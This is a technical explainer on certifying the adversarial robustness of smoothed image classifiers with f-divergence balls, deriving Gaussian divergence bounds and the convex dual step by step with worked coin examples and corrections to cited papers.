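# Black-box robustness certificates from worst-case expectations over divergence balls

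## Background on smoothed classifiers and divergences

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier will return the same prediction for every version of an input that differs from the original by no more than a stated amount. Most certification methods analyse the classifier's internal structure, but black-box methods use only its predictions. They add random noise to the input many times, count how often the classifier returns each class, and calculate how much those counts could change if someone had altered the input before the noise was added. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) generalises this approach. It treats the noisy inputs as a probability distribution and lets an imagined adversary replace it with any distribution in a "divergence ball", the set of distributions that differ from the original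 by at most a fixed amount on a chosen measure. The prediction is certified if the average of a suitable score is not negative for any distribution in the ball.

### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

Image classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures often fail on deliberately altered ones. Given a correctly classified image x, an adversary can usually find a change δ, called an adversarial perturbation, so small that x + δ looks just like x to a person but a neural network assigns it to another class (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019). A classic example is a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, 2018). Researchers have proposed many training methods to defend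 against such attacks, but stronger attacks have since defeated most of them. Testing a defence can show only that a particular attack failed, so researchers want proofs of robustness.

A proof needs an exact description of the changes it covers. The usual choice is every δ whose size is at most some R. For an input made of n numbers, such as pixel intensities, three measures of size (norms) are standard:

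- ℓ1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|, the total change;
- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance;
- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single number.

The inputs x + δ within the limit form a norm ball around x. When the input has only two numbers, the ball is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certified methods. The three norms differ much more for a real picture, so a radius means little without its norm. Cohen and colleagues note that, on a scale where intensities run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of size 1 could move one pixel by 255 levels, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The single-pixel change has size 1 in all three norms, while the spread-out change has an ℓ1 size of about 31 and an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03.

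A certificate of radius R at x proves that the prediction is the same everywhere in the ball of radius R around x. The certified radius is the largest R for which the method can prove this. It is often smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different class, because most methods are conservative and sometimes fail to prove this even when no harmful perturbation exists.

A certificate does not show that the prediction is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with an average score of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, though the classifier is useless. They also observe that an adversarial example can be certified if it lies far enough inside the region of the wrong class. Researchers with labelled test data can avoid the problem by counting only the certificates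 for correct predictions, but someone running the classifier on new inputs has no labels to check against. A norm-ball certificate is also unlikely to cover a rotation or shift of the whole picture, because this is usually a huge change in all three norms.

### Why methods that read the weights are hard to scale

Verifying a network's robustness exactly is hard even when its weights are available. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any fixed pattern of units on and off, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check over a ball. But l layers of w units each can have up to 2^(lw) patterns. Exact verification is NP-complete, and Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius that is even a constant fraction of the true one.

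Designers of white-box methods have therefore had to choose between handling larger networks and certifying larger radii. They can search the patterns exactly, or they can replace each unit with a looser shape that is easier to handle (a relaxation) and accept a smaller radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked beyond about 100,000 activations, and networks of that size needed a special kind of training that made them less expressive. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, exact methods reached CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, the more scalable relaxations reached Tiny ImageNet, and only smoothing reached ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs.

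Those limits have since moved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the annual contest for white-box tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, pushes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. It supports convolutional, recurrent and Transformer networks, and its team entered every benchmark, including one named for VGG-16 (a large image classifier) and one for vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The contest rules allow up to six hours of computing time per benchmark, so a benchmark with 100 input images would get 3.6 minutes per image.

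A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works even for someone who has no access to the weights, such as a customer using a model on another company's servers. Each certificate requires a large number of queries, though, as Cullen and colleagues note, these can all run in parallel.

### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier h can be any function that takes an input and returns a class. We can query h but not inspect it. The smoothing distribution is the distribution from which we draw randomised versions of an input, usually by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that h gives most often on these noisy versions. We write pA for the probability that h returns this class and pB for the probability that it returns the runner-up. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA, and the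 winner is the class with probability above 1/2.

A toy example shows why voting helps. Suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier returns class A below 1 and class B from 1 upwards, except that it also wrongly returns B between 0.10 and 0.12. It returns A at x = 0, but a perturbation of 0.11 changes the output to B. If we smooth the classifier with Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the noisy inputs are classified as A with probability 0.833 around x = 0 and 0.805 around x = 0.11. The smoothed classifier returns A at both points because few noisy inputs fall in the flawed interval and a shift of 0.11 is small compared with σ.

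Smoothing doesn't fix the base classifier's flaw. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the vote as their prediction. More noise masks larger perturbations but also destroys more of the picture, and past some point the base classifier starts guessing. For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so in practice it is estimated from a finite sample, and the certificate has to account for a small probability of error.

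### Averages under two distributions

The expectation of a function g under a distribution ρ, written E_ρ[g], is the average value of g when its inputs are drawn from ρ. The vote probability pA is the expectation of the function that is 1 where the base classifier returns A and 0 elsewhere.

Two distributions matter for a certificate. The reference distribution ρ describes the noisy inputs around the unperturbed x. The perturbed distribution ν describes the noisy inputs after an adversary has moved x to x + δ. Their likelihood ratio at a point z is

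r(z) = ν(z) / ρ(z),

the density of ν there divided by the density of ρ. It measures how much more common z has become. Two facts about r do most of the work later. Its average under ρ is always 1, because ν is a probability distribution and has to sum to 1. And for any function g,

E_ν[g] = E_ρ[r · g].

The left side is an average over inputs that the adversary controls, and the right side is an average over noise around the original x. The rule needs ρ to be positive wherever ν is. Gaussian noise always satisfies this because its density is positive everywhere. Uniform noise on a box does not, because a shifted box covers some points that had probability zero before the shift.

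A vote between two classes behaves like a biased coin. Let ρ give heads with probability 0.8 and ν give heads with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for heads and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for tails, and its average under ρ is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, as required. If heads scores +1 and tails scores −1, the average score is 0.6 under ρ and 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 under ν, so heads still wins under ν but by a smaller margin.

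### f-divergences

An f-divergence turns the likelihood ratio into one number for how far ν has moved from ρ. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average it under ρ:

D_f(ν‖ρ) = E_ρ[f(r)].

If the two distributions are identical, r is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, because f is convex and so the average of f(r) is at least f of the average of r, which is f(1) = 0. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) catalogues many members of the family. Five of them recur in work on certificates, and the right-hand column gives their values for the two coins.

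| Divergence | f(r) | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | r ln r | 0.105 |
| χ² (chi-squared) | (r − 1)² | 0.25 |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(r − 1) | 0.2 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ (√r − 1)² | 0.024 |
| Hockey-stick, threshold γ | max(r − γ, 0) | 0.1 at γ = 1.5 |

The χ² divergence is the weighted average of each ratio's squared distance from 1: 0.8 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.2 × (2 − 1)² = 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. The KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 × ln 2, or −0.173 + 0.277, which is about 0.105. Tails, the outcome that became more common, contributes most of the χ² sum and the only positive term in the KL sum. The order of the two distributions also matters, since swapping the coins changes the χ² divergence to 0.167.

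Conventions differ between authors. Sason and Verdú, for example, omit the ½ in total variation, so their values are twice as large. Adding a multiple of r − 1 to f does not change the divergence, because r − 1 averages to zero. The hockey-stick divergence is named for the graph of its f, which is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line. At γ = 1, the divergence equals total variation. For γ below 1, f is not zero at r = 1, so one has to subtract 1 − γ to make the divergence between identical distributions zero.

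The five divergences differ mainly in how heavily they penalise large ratios. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 under ρ and the adversary raises it to 0.1. The total variation is 0.099, less than half its value for the coins, but the χ² divergence is about 9.8, nearly forty times its value for the coins. The choice of divergence therefore determines which adversaries fall inside a ball of a given size, and it can change the certified radius for the same vote.

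All f-divergences also satisfy the data-processing inequality, meaning that applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. For any base classifier, the distributions of its votes around x and x + δ are therefore at least as close as the distributions of the noisy inputs.

The Rényi divergence is a near relation. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(ν‖ρ) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_ρ[r^α].

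The Rényi divergence is a strictly increasing function of an f-divergence, the Hellinger divergence of order α, which has f(r) = (r^α − 1)/(α − 1). It is not itself an f-divergence, because its logarithm is outside the average. Every Rényi ball is therefore also an f-divergence ball with a converted radius. At α = 2 the Hellinger divergence is χ², and the Rényi divergence is ln(1 + χ²), which for the coins is ln 1.25, or about 0.223. As α falls towards 1, the Rényi divergence approaches KL.

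### A short history of smoothing

Early proposals to classify noisy copies of an input came without a proof of robustness. Lecuyer and colleagues supplied one in 2018 using differential privacy, which hides individual records in a database by randomising whatever is computed from it. It requires that changing a record raise the probability of any set of outputs to at most e^a times the old value, plus a small constant b. Equivalently, the hockey-stick divergence with γ = e^a is at most b. When pixels are treated as records, the same condition limits how much a perturbation can change the votes. The resulting defence, PixelDP, was the first certified one to work at ImageNet scale, but its radii were much smaller than the perturbations the smoothed classifier could withstand. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) got larger radii from the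 Rényi divergence. They calculated the smallest divergence at which a different class could win the vote, and compared it with the divergence that a perturbation δ causes between two Gaussians, α‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). Cohen and colleagues then found the exact ℓ2 radius for Gaussian noise, the largest that anyone can certify from the vote probabilities alone. These results depended on particular kinds of noise and simple norm bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues allowed arbitrary smoothing distributions and used f-divergences to limit the adversary, which made guarantees possible in any ℓp norm, as Hayes (2020) notes in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*.

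## From a stable prediction to the sign of a worst-case average

If the smoothed classifier returns class c at an input x, a certificate of radius R must show that it also returns c at every x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R. Dvijotham and colleagues test this by giving each competing class a score whose average is positive when c is ahead of that class. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same argument to a defence that adds noise to a model's weights instead of its inputs.

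### One score for each rival

Pick a rival class c′ and score every noisy input z by the base classifier's answer:

φ(z) = +1 if h(z) = c, −1 if h(z) = c′, and 0 otherwise.

This function is the specification. Its average under any distribution ν is +1 times the probability of c, plus −1 times the probability of c′, so

E_ν[φ] = P_ν[h(z) = c] − P_ν[h(z) = c′].

The average is the lead of c over c′ as a share of the votes. A classifier with K classes has K − 1 specifications, one for each rival class c′.

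Suppose the classifier assigns 60% of the noisy inputs around x to A, 25% to B and 15% to C. A leads B by 0.35 and C by 0.45. If a perturbation changes the shares to 38%, 22% and 40%, A still leads B by 0.16, but its lead over C is −0.02, so the prediction changes to C. The test has to cover every rival because the class that overtakes A may not be the runner-up at x.

Each δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R gives its own perturbed distribution, which for additive noise is ρ moved by δ with no change of shape. Call the collection of all these distributions the shifted set. The problem for one rival is then:

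minimise E_ν[φ] over every ν in the shifted set.

Leaving ties aside, the smoothed classifier returns c throughout the norm ball if and only if this minimum is non-negative for every rival. If all the minima are non-negative, then no rival has more votes than c at any allowed x + δ, so the classifier returns c there. If the minimum for some rival c′ is negative, then c′ has more votes than c at some allowed x + δ, so the classifier does not return c there.

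A cruder version of the test needs only one specification, which scores c as +1 and every other class as −1. A non-negative average then means c has at least half of the votes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier implementations usually did this even where the theory allowed a separate runner-up. This avoids estimating a second probability, but it can reject a safe prediction. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, the leading class wins by 15 percentage points, but its average score is −0.10.

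### Ties at zero

A minimum of exactly zero means that c and a rival have equal shares at some perturbed input. Without its flawed interval, the earlier toy classifier returns A below 1 and B from 1 upwards. With noise of σ = 1 as before, A gets 84.1% of the votes at x = 0. At x = 1, the noise is centred on the boundary and each class gets exactly half. The minimum over all shifts up to 1 is therefore zero, and the prediction at x = 1 depends on the tie-breaking rule. It is still A if ties go to the class that comes first in the alphabet, but B if they go to the last.

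The proof by Xie and colleagues treats a non-negative average as a win for c, which is correct only when ties go to c. A stable prediction always implies that no minimum is negative, and strictly positive minima always imply a stable prediction, so only a minimum of zero is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the combined share of all the other classes to be strictly below one half.

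### Replacing the shifted set with a ball

So far we have only restated the problem, because finding the minimum over the shifted set is as hard as finding the best possible attack on the smoothed classifier. For a CIFAR-10 image, δ has 3,072 entries, the lead of c can rise and fall many times as δ varies, and each new δ needs a new round of votes. We can't test every perturbation this way.

Dvijotham and colleagues instead let the adversary choose any ν in the divergence ball D_f(ν‖ρ) ≤ ε, with ε large enough that the ball contains every shifted copy of the noise. So if the average of φ is non-negative under every ν in the ball, it is non-negative under every shifted copy, and the prediction is stable.

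Unlike the shifted set, the ball is convex. Because f is convex, any mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball. A mixture of two shifted Gaussians usually has two humps or a wider one, so it is not a shifted Gaussian. The average of φ is linear in ν, so minimising it over the ball is a convex problem, and its dual has only two unknowns.

The second advantage is that the minimum over the ball depends only on the vote probabilities around x. For any ν in the ball, with likelihood ratio r, we can replace r by its average within each of three regions: where h returns c, where it returns c′, and everywhere else. The new distribution gives the regions the same probabilities as ν, so the average of φ does not change. The divergence cannot increase, again because f is convex. The adversary therefore gains nothing by treating two points in the same region differently, and we need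 to know only each region's probability under ρ, not its location. Black-box queries can estimate these probabilities.

We therefore also need to test only the runner-up in the ball. If we relabel some of the other noisy inputs in favour of a less popular rival until it has as many votes as the runner-up, we can only lower φ and hence the rival's minimum, which then equals the runner-up's. So if the runner-up's minimum is non-negative, every other rival's is too. In the earlier example, where C overtook A although B was the runner-up, the ball would also have contained a distribution under which B did at least as well against A.

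If the minimum over the ball of radius ε is zero or more, no distribution strictly inside the ball can give a tie. Suppose one did. We could mix in a very small amount of a distribution under which h always returns the rival, and the mixture would still be in the ball but have a negative average, a contradiction. This argument works for all the divergences in the table below whenever the rival gets some votes under ρ. With Gaussian noise, every shift shorter than R lies strictly inside the ball that fits R, so among shifts of length up to R, only those of length exactly R can give a tie.

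The cost is that the test is no longer necessary. Return to the classifier with its boundary at 1 and consider shifts of up to 0.9. None of them changes the prediction, since even at 0.9 A gets 54% of the votes. The KL ball that contains these shifts has radius 0.9²/2 = 0.405. Now build a different distribution by scaling down the density of ρ below 1 and scaling it up above 1, until A has 49% of the votes. Its KL divergence from ρ is

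0.49 · ln(0.49/0.841) + 0.51 · ln(0.51/0.159) ≈ 0.33.

This distribution is inside the ball and B wins under it, so the KL test fails. No perturbation of the input could produce this distribution, because its density jumps at the boundary and a shifted Gaussian has a continuous density.

Yang and colleagues describe the relaxation for several divergences at once. The adversary must then stay inside every ball, so the set is smaller and the minimum is at least as high. The certificate remains valid as long as each ball contains the shifted set. If the list includes every hockey-stick divergence, the relaxation adds no loss beyond that of knowing only the votes.

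### Which equivalences survive

The divergence ball contains the shifted set, as Yang and colleagues state. Xie and colleagues write the two as equal in their restatement, which is wrong for Gaussian noise. The shifted set contains only Gaussians of the original width. A KL ball large enough for shifts of 0.28σ has a radius of 0.039, so it also contains a Gaussian centred on x with a standard deviation 20% larger in one direction, whose divergence is 0.038.

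The difference matters because the appendix has several "if and only if" statements, and they do not all mean what they appear to mean:

- A stable prediction is equivalent to non-negative minima over the shifted set. This is correct, apart from ties.
- Xie and colleagues then widen the test from the classifier's own specifications to every specification that equals +1 with probability at least pA and −1 with probability at most pB. For a particular classifier only the "if" survives. The test can fail because some other classifier with the same votes would be vulnerable.
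- Their main theorem says that the classifier is certified over the divergence ball exactly when the optimal value of a convex problem is non-negative. This holds as a statement about the minimum over the ball. As a statement about real perturbations, it again gives only the "if".
- The closed formula they derive for KL divergence has the same status, because it is the theorem worked out for one choice of f.

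None of this undermines their certificates, because the result they use in practice is one-way: if the divergence is at most a certain value, the prediction does not change.

### The size of the ball under Gaussian noise

A user cares about the size of a perturbation, but the ball's radius is measured in divergence. To relate the two, we need the largest divergence that an allowed perturbation can cause.

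For Gaussian noise this takes a few lines. Let s = ‖δ‖₂/σ be the length of the shift in units of the noise. Let t be the position of a noisy input along the direction of δ, measured from x in the same units. Under ρ, t is a standard normal variable, and under ν it is normal with mean s. In every other direction the two densities are identical and cancel, which leaves

r = exp(st − s²/2).

The KL divergence is the average of ln r under ν. Since t has mean s under ν, the divergence equals s² − s²/2 = s²/2, or ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²).

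The Rényi divergence needs the average of r^α under ρ. For a standard normal t, the average of exp(at) is exp(a²/2), so

E_ρ[r^α] = exp(α²s²/2 − αs²/2) = exp(α(α − 1)s²/2).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives αs²/2, or α‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). The χ² divergence is E_ρ[r²] − 1, so setting α = 2 gives exp(s²) − 1. The squared Hellinger divergence is 1 − E_ρ[√r], so it follows from the same formula with α = 1/2. For the hockey-stick divergence, r exceeds γ exactly when t exceeds s/2 + (ln γ)/s, and the divergence is the probability of that event under ν minus γ times its probability under ρ. Total variation is the case γ = 1. In the table, Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

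| Divergence | Value for a shift of s | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | s²/2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rényi, order α (values for α = 2) | αs²/2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| χ² | exp(s²) − 1 | 0.284 | 1.72 | 53.6 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − exp(−s²/8) | 0.031 | 0.118 | 0.393 |
| Total variation | 2Φ(s/2) − 1 | 0.197 | 0.383 | 0.683 |
| Hockey-stick (values for γ = 1.5) | Φ(s/2 − (ln γ)/s) − γΦ(−s/2 − (ln γ)/s) | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.616 |

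All of these depend on δ only through its ℓ2 length and increase with that length. A ball just large enough to contain one shift of length R therefore contains every shift of length up to R, in every direction and for any number of pixels.

In practice, we find the largest ε for which the minimum is still non-negative and convert it into a certified radius R. This radius is σ√(2ε) for KL, σ√(2ε/α) for Rényi, and σ√ln(1 + ε) for χ². If a prediction passes the KL test up to ε = 0.2 and the noise has σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32.

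Overestimating the divergence that a shift causes only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, but underestimating it invalidates the proof, because some shifts then fall outside the ball. Hayes gives the KL divergence between two Gaussians as ‖δ‖₂²/σ², which is twice the correct value, so the KL radii in that comparison are valid but too small by a factor of √2. The error probably comes from a change of convention, since Hayes also works with a generalised Gaussian whose parameter σ corresponds to a variance of σ²/2, and the formula is correct for that noise.

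### Other noises and other norms

The Gaussian calculation was easy because the divergence depends only on the ℓ2 length of δ. For another kind of noise, the divergence may depend on the direction of δ or on several norms at once. We have to find its largest value over the allowed perturbations separately for each combination of noise, norm and divergence.

Gaussian noise still works when only the norm changes. A vector's ℓ2 length is never larger than its ℓ1 length, so the ball for ℓ2 shifts of size R also covers ℓ1 shifts of size R. The worst ℓ∞ shift of size R changes all n coordinates by R and has an ℓ2 length of R√n, so the KL ball must have a radius of nR²/(2σ²). On CIFAR-10, where √n is about 55, the certified ℓ∞ radius is about 55 times smaller than the ℓ2 radius.

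Other noises bring their own algebra. Hayes considers noise with density proportional to exp(−|z/σ|⁴) in each coordinate, intended for ℓ4 perturbations. The KL divergence turns out to be

‖δ‖₄⁴/σ⁴ + 2.03 · ‖δ‖₂²/σ²,

with the constant rounded. An ℓ2 term has appeared although the noise and the norm seem to match. To get a bound in terms of R alone, Hayes uses the fact that ‖δ‖₂ is at most n^(1/4) times ‖δ‖₄. On CIFAR-10 this turns the second term into about 112 · R²/σ².

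If the noise is uniform on a box, any shift puts some noisy inputs where ρ has no density. The KL and χ² divergences are then infinite, so no KL or χ² ball of finite radius contains the shifted set. Total variation stays finite. If the box extends λ to either side of x in each coordinate, an ℓ1 shift of size R gives a total variation distance of at most R/(2λ).

Yang and colleagues object that this step limits the whole framework. They say that the convex problem is straightforward and that finding ε is the hard part. By their account, Dvijotham and colleagues could find it for noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_p) against ℓp perturbations, but not against perturbations measured in any other norm. Matching the norms helps because, by the triangle inequality, shifting noise of scale λ by δ changes its density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖_p/λ). This bound on r limits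 every f-divergence. Yang and colleagues also quote Dvijotham and colleagues as saying that they used hockey-stick divergences only with Gaussian noise because these divergences are generally harder to estimate.

Their own alternative, the differential method, does not use a ball. It calculates how fast a class's probability can grow when the input starts to move in the worst direction, and adds up that growth until the probability reaches one half. For Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), this gives an ℓ∞ radius of approximately λΦ⁻¹(pA)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

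The objection correctly describes which cases had been worked out, but it overstates the obstacle. Laplace noise is independent in each coordinate, and KL divergences add up across independent coordinates. A shift of uλ in one coordinate contributes u + exp(−u) − 1. This function is convex, so the worst ℓ1 shift of size R changes only one coordinate, while the worst ℓ∞ shift changes all n coordinates by R. For a CIFAR-10 image and R = 0.01λ, the KL balls need radii of about 0.00005 for ℓ1 and 0.153 for ℓ∞. The second radius is 3,072 times the first, but it is exact, even though Laplace noise is not matched to the ℓ∞ norm. It also leads to a certified radius that shrinks like 1/√n, as does the radius from the differential method.

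The difficulty is more serious for noise whose coordinates depend on each other, such as noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_∞), because the divergence no longer splits into a sum. It is still possible to bound one norm by another and accept a larger ball, but the bound usually gets looser as the number of pixels grows. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) builds a more general framework on a "maximal relative Rényi divergence", which applies to different norms and types of noise. Getting a radius from it still requires bounding that divergence for the particular noise and norm.

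## The convex dual, step by step

The divergence-ball test requires the lowest average of φ under any ν with D_f(ν‖ρ) ≤ ε. Each ν is a probability distribution over images, so nobody can search all the candidates directly. Dvijotham and colleagues reduced the problem to a maximisation over two numbers, and Xie and colleagues later wrote out a proof line by line. The proof uses the two facts about the likelihood ratio from the background section and the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces each constraint with a penalty.

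Our running example is the two coins from the background section. The reference coin gives heads with probability 0.8, and heads scores +1 while tails scores −1. The adversary may use any coin whose χ² divergence from the reference coin is at most 0.25. This is the same problem as a vote between two classes with pA = 0.8.

### From distributions to likelihood ratios

Let r be the likelihood ratio of ν to ρ, and from here on let E always mean an average under ρ. The average score under ν is then E[rφ], the divergence is E[f(r)], and ν has total probability 1 exactly when E[r] = 1. The problem becomes:

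minimise E[rφ] over all functions r ≥ 0, subject to E[r] = 1 and E[f(r)] ≤ ε.

Any r that meets these constraints defines a distribution whose density is r times that of ρ, so the two problems have the same answer. The problem written in terms of r no longer contains ν. It uses only averages over ρ, which we chose and can sample from.

For the coin, r is two numbers, a for heads and b for tails. The condition 0.8a + 0.2b = 1 gives b = 5 − 4a, which makes the χ² divergence 4(1 − a)² and the average score 1.6a − 1. The divergence is at most 0.25 when a is between 0.75 and 1.25, so the lowest average is 0.2, at a = 0.75 and b = 2. The worst coin therefore gives heads with probability 0.6, the same as the second coin in the background section. We can't solve for r this way with a CIFAR-10 image, because r is then a function of 3,072 numbers.

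Writing ν as r times ρ assumes that ν has no probability where ρ has none. This excludes nothing from a KL or χ² ball, because any other ν has infinite divergence, but it can exclude distributions from a total variation ball. Suppose the noise is uniform on a box and the base classifier returns A everywhere inside the box and B everywhere outside. Every noisy input scores +1, so E[rφ] = 1 for every r, and every perturbation would pass the test, even one that moves the whole box into the region where the classifier returns B. The true minimum over the total variation ball is 1 − 2ε, because the adversary can move a share ε of the probability outside the box. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) proves the dual both with and without the assumption. Without it, the dual has an extra condition on the multipliers, which depends on the lowest score anywhere,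 not just the lowest score the noise can reach. Gaussian noise never needs this condition.

### Two multipliers and a pointwise minimum

Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the divergence constraint and a multiplier κ, of either sign, to the total:

L(r, λ, κ) = E[rφ] + λ(E[f(r)] − ε) + κ(1 − E[r]).

If r meets the constraints, the λ term is zero or negative and the κ term is zero, so L is at most E[rφ]. Now drop the constraints and minimise L over every r ≥ 0. Collecting the terms that contain r gives

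L = κ − λε + E[λf(r) − r(κ − φ)].

Without the constraints, nothing ties the value of r at one noisy input to its value at another. We can therefore minimise the bracket separately at each z, which is an ordinary one-variable problem. Its answer, with the sign reversed, is the convex conjugate of λf,

(λf)*(u) = the largest value of uv − λf(v) over v ≥ 0,

evaluated at u = κ − φ(z). What is left depends on only two numbers:

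g(λ, κ) = κ − λε − E[(λf)*(κ − φ)].

The central theorem is that, for ε > 0, the lowest average of φ over the ball equals the largest value of g over λ ≥ 0 and κ. The certificate holds if this value is not negative.

For χ², where f(v) = (v − 1)², the best v is 1 + u/(2λ), or zero if that is negative. When it is not negative, the conjugate is u + u²/(4λ). For the coin at λ = 0.8 and κ = 0.6, heads has u = −0.4 and a conjugate of −0.35, while tails has u = 1.6 and a conjugate of 2.4. So g = 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.2, which is the minimum we found by hand.

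The last line of this derivation should say that the minimum of L equals g, by the definition of the conjugate. Xie and colleagues write instead that the minimum is at most g. If it could be smaller, g might overestimate the worst case and the certificate would be unsafe. Since the two are equal, the theorem still holds.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) applies the same derivation to a network with noise on both its weights and its input. The adversary can alter only the input, so the proof first averages r over the weights and then continues as above.

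### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

Take any λ ≥ 0, any κ and any r in the ball. Since g is the minimum of L over all r, and L is at most E[rφ] for an r in the ball,

g(λ, κ) ≤ L(r, λ, κ) ≤ E[rφ].

This is weak duality. It means that every pair of multipliers, however badly chosen, gives a number that the true minimum cannot be below. Some choices for the coin, whose true minimum is 0.2:

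| λ | κ | g(λ, κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.025 |

The pair of multipliers in the last row fails to certify a prediction that is safe, but no pair can certify an unsafe one. If a solver stops too early or returns slightly wrong multipliers, the certified radius may be smaller than it could have been, but the certificate is still valid.

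Searching for the worst r directly, by contrast, overstates the safety margin if it stops too early. For example, the ratios 0.8 for heads and 1.8 for tails are inside the ball and give an average of 0.28, which is above the minimum. With a different threshold, an error like this could lead us to approve a prediction that fails. It is still useful to run both the dual and the direct search, because they bound the minimum from below and above. Here it must lie between 0.19 and 0.28, so a better solver could raise the dual bound by at most about 0.09.

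The guarantee covers the choice of λ and κ, but not errors in computing g once they are chosen. An average over a finite number of noisy inputs can be too high by chance, so it needs a separate statistical correction.

Good multipliers are easy to find because g is concave. For each fixed r, L is linear in λ and κ, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Every local maximum of g is therefore a global maximum, and a standard convex solver can find it from any starting point.

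### Why the best multipliers lose nothing

Under weak duality alone, even the best g could fall short of the true minimum. When ε > 0, strong duality holds, so the best g equals the true minimum. The proof is mostly geometry.

Each r ≥ 0, whether or not it averages to 1, has a total E[r], a divergence E[f(r)] and a score E[rφ]. Let S be the set of points (u₀, u, t) for which some r has total u₀, divergence at most u and score at most t. This set is convex because the total and the score are linear in r and the divergence is convex in r. If m is the minimum score over the ball, then (1, ε, m) is on the boundary of S, since otherwise some r in the ball would have a score below m.

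At any boundary point of a convex set there is a plane with the whole set on one side. Suppose for the moment that this plane is not vertical, meaning that its equation involves t. We can then scale the equation so that

t + λ(u − ε) + κ(1 − u₀) ≥ m at every point of S,

with λ ≥ 0 because S extends without limit in the direction of larger u. For the point that belongs to a given r, the left side is L(r, λ, κ). So L is at least m for every r, and therefore g(λ, κ) ≥ m. Weak duality says that g is at most m, so the two are equal.

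We still need to rule out a vertical plane, which would satisfy λ(u − ε) + κ(1 − u₀) ≥ 0 on all of S with λ and κ not both zero. At r = 1, which is the distribution ρ itself, the total is 1 and the divergence is 0, so the inequality becomes −λε ≥ 0 and λ must be zero. Setting r = 0.99 everywhere makes 1 − u₀ positive, and setting r = 1.01 everywhere makes it negative, so κ must also be zero and no such plane exists.

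The argument works because r = 1 is strictly feasible, meaning that it satisfies the divergence constraint with strict inequality. It needs only ε > 0 and an f that is finite just either side of 1. The theorem of Kuhn and colleagues has matching conditions, a positive radius and an f that is continuous at 1. All five divergences in the background table qualify. By their account, Ben-Tal and colleagues proved an equality of this kind in 2013 for reference distributions with finitely many outcomes, and Shapiro extended it to general ones in 2017 using infinite-dimensional analysis. Kuhn and colleagues used only finite-dimensional tools, which makes sense because the problem has only two constraints, even though r may have infinitely many values.

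At ε = 0 the proof fails, although the answer is still right in the limit. The ball contains only ρ, so the minimum for the coin is its ordinary average, 0.6. With κ = 0.6 and any large enough λ, g is 0.6 − 0.16/λ, which approaches 0.6 as λ grows but never reaches it.

### The worst-case likelihood ratio

The pointwise minimisation also shows what the adversary's best distribution looks like. When f is smooth, the worst r at a noisy input z solves

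λf′(r) = κ − φ(z),

or is zero if the equation has no positive solution. Since f′ increases with r, the worst distribution makes low-scoring inputs more common and high-scoring ones rarer. For χ² the ratio is a straight line in the score, 1 + (κ − φ)/(2λ), cut off at zero. For KL it is proportional to exp(−φ/λ), so every outcome keeps some probability. A χ² adversary with a large enough budget removes outcomes entirely. In the coin example this happens at ε = 4, when the worst coin always lands tails.

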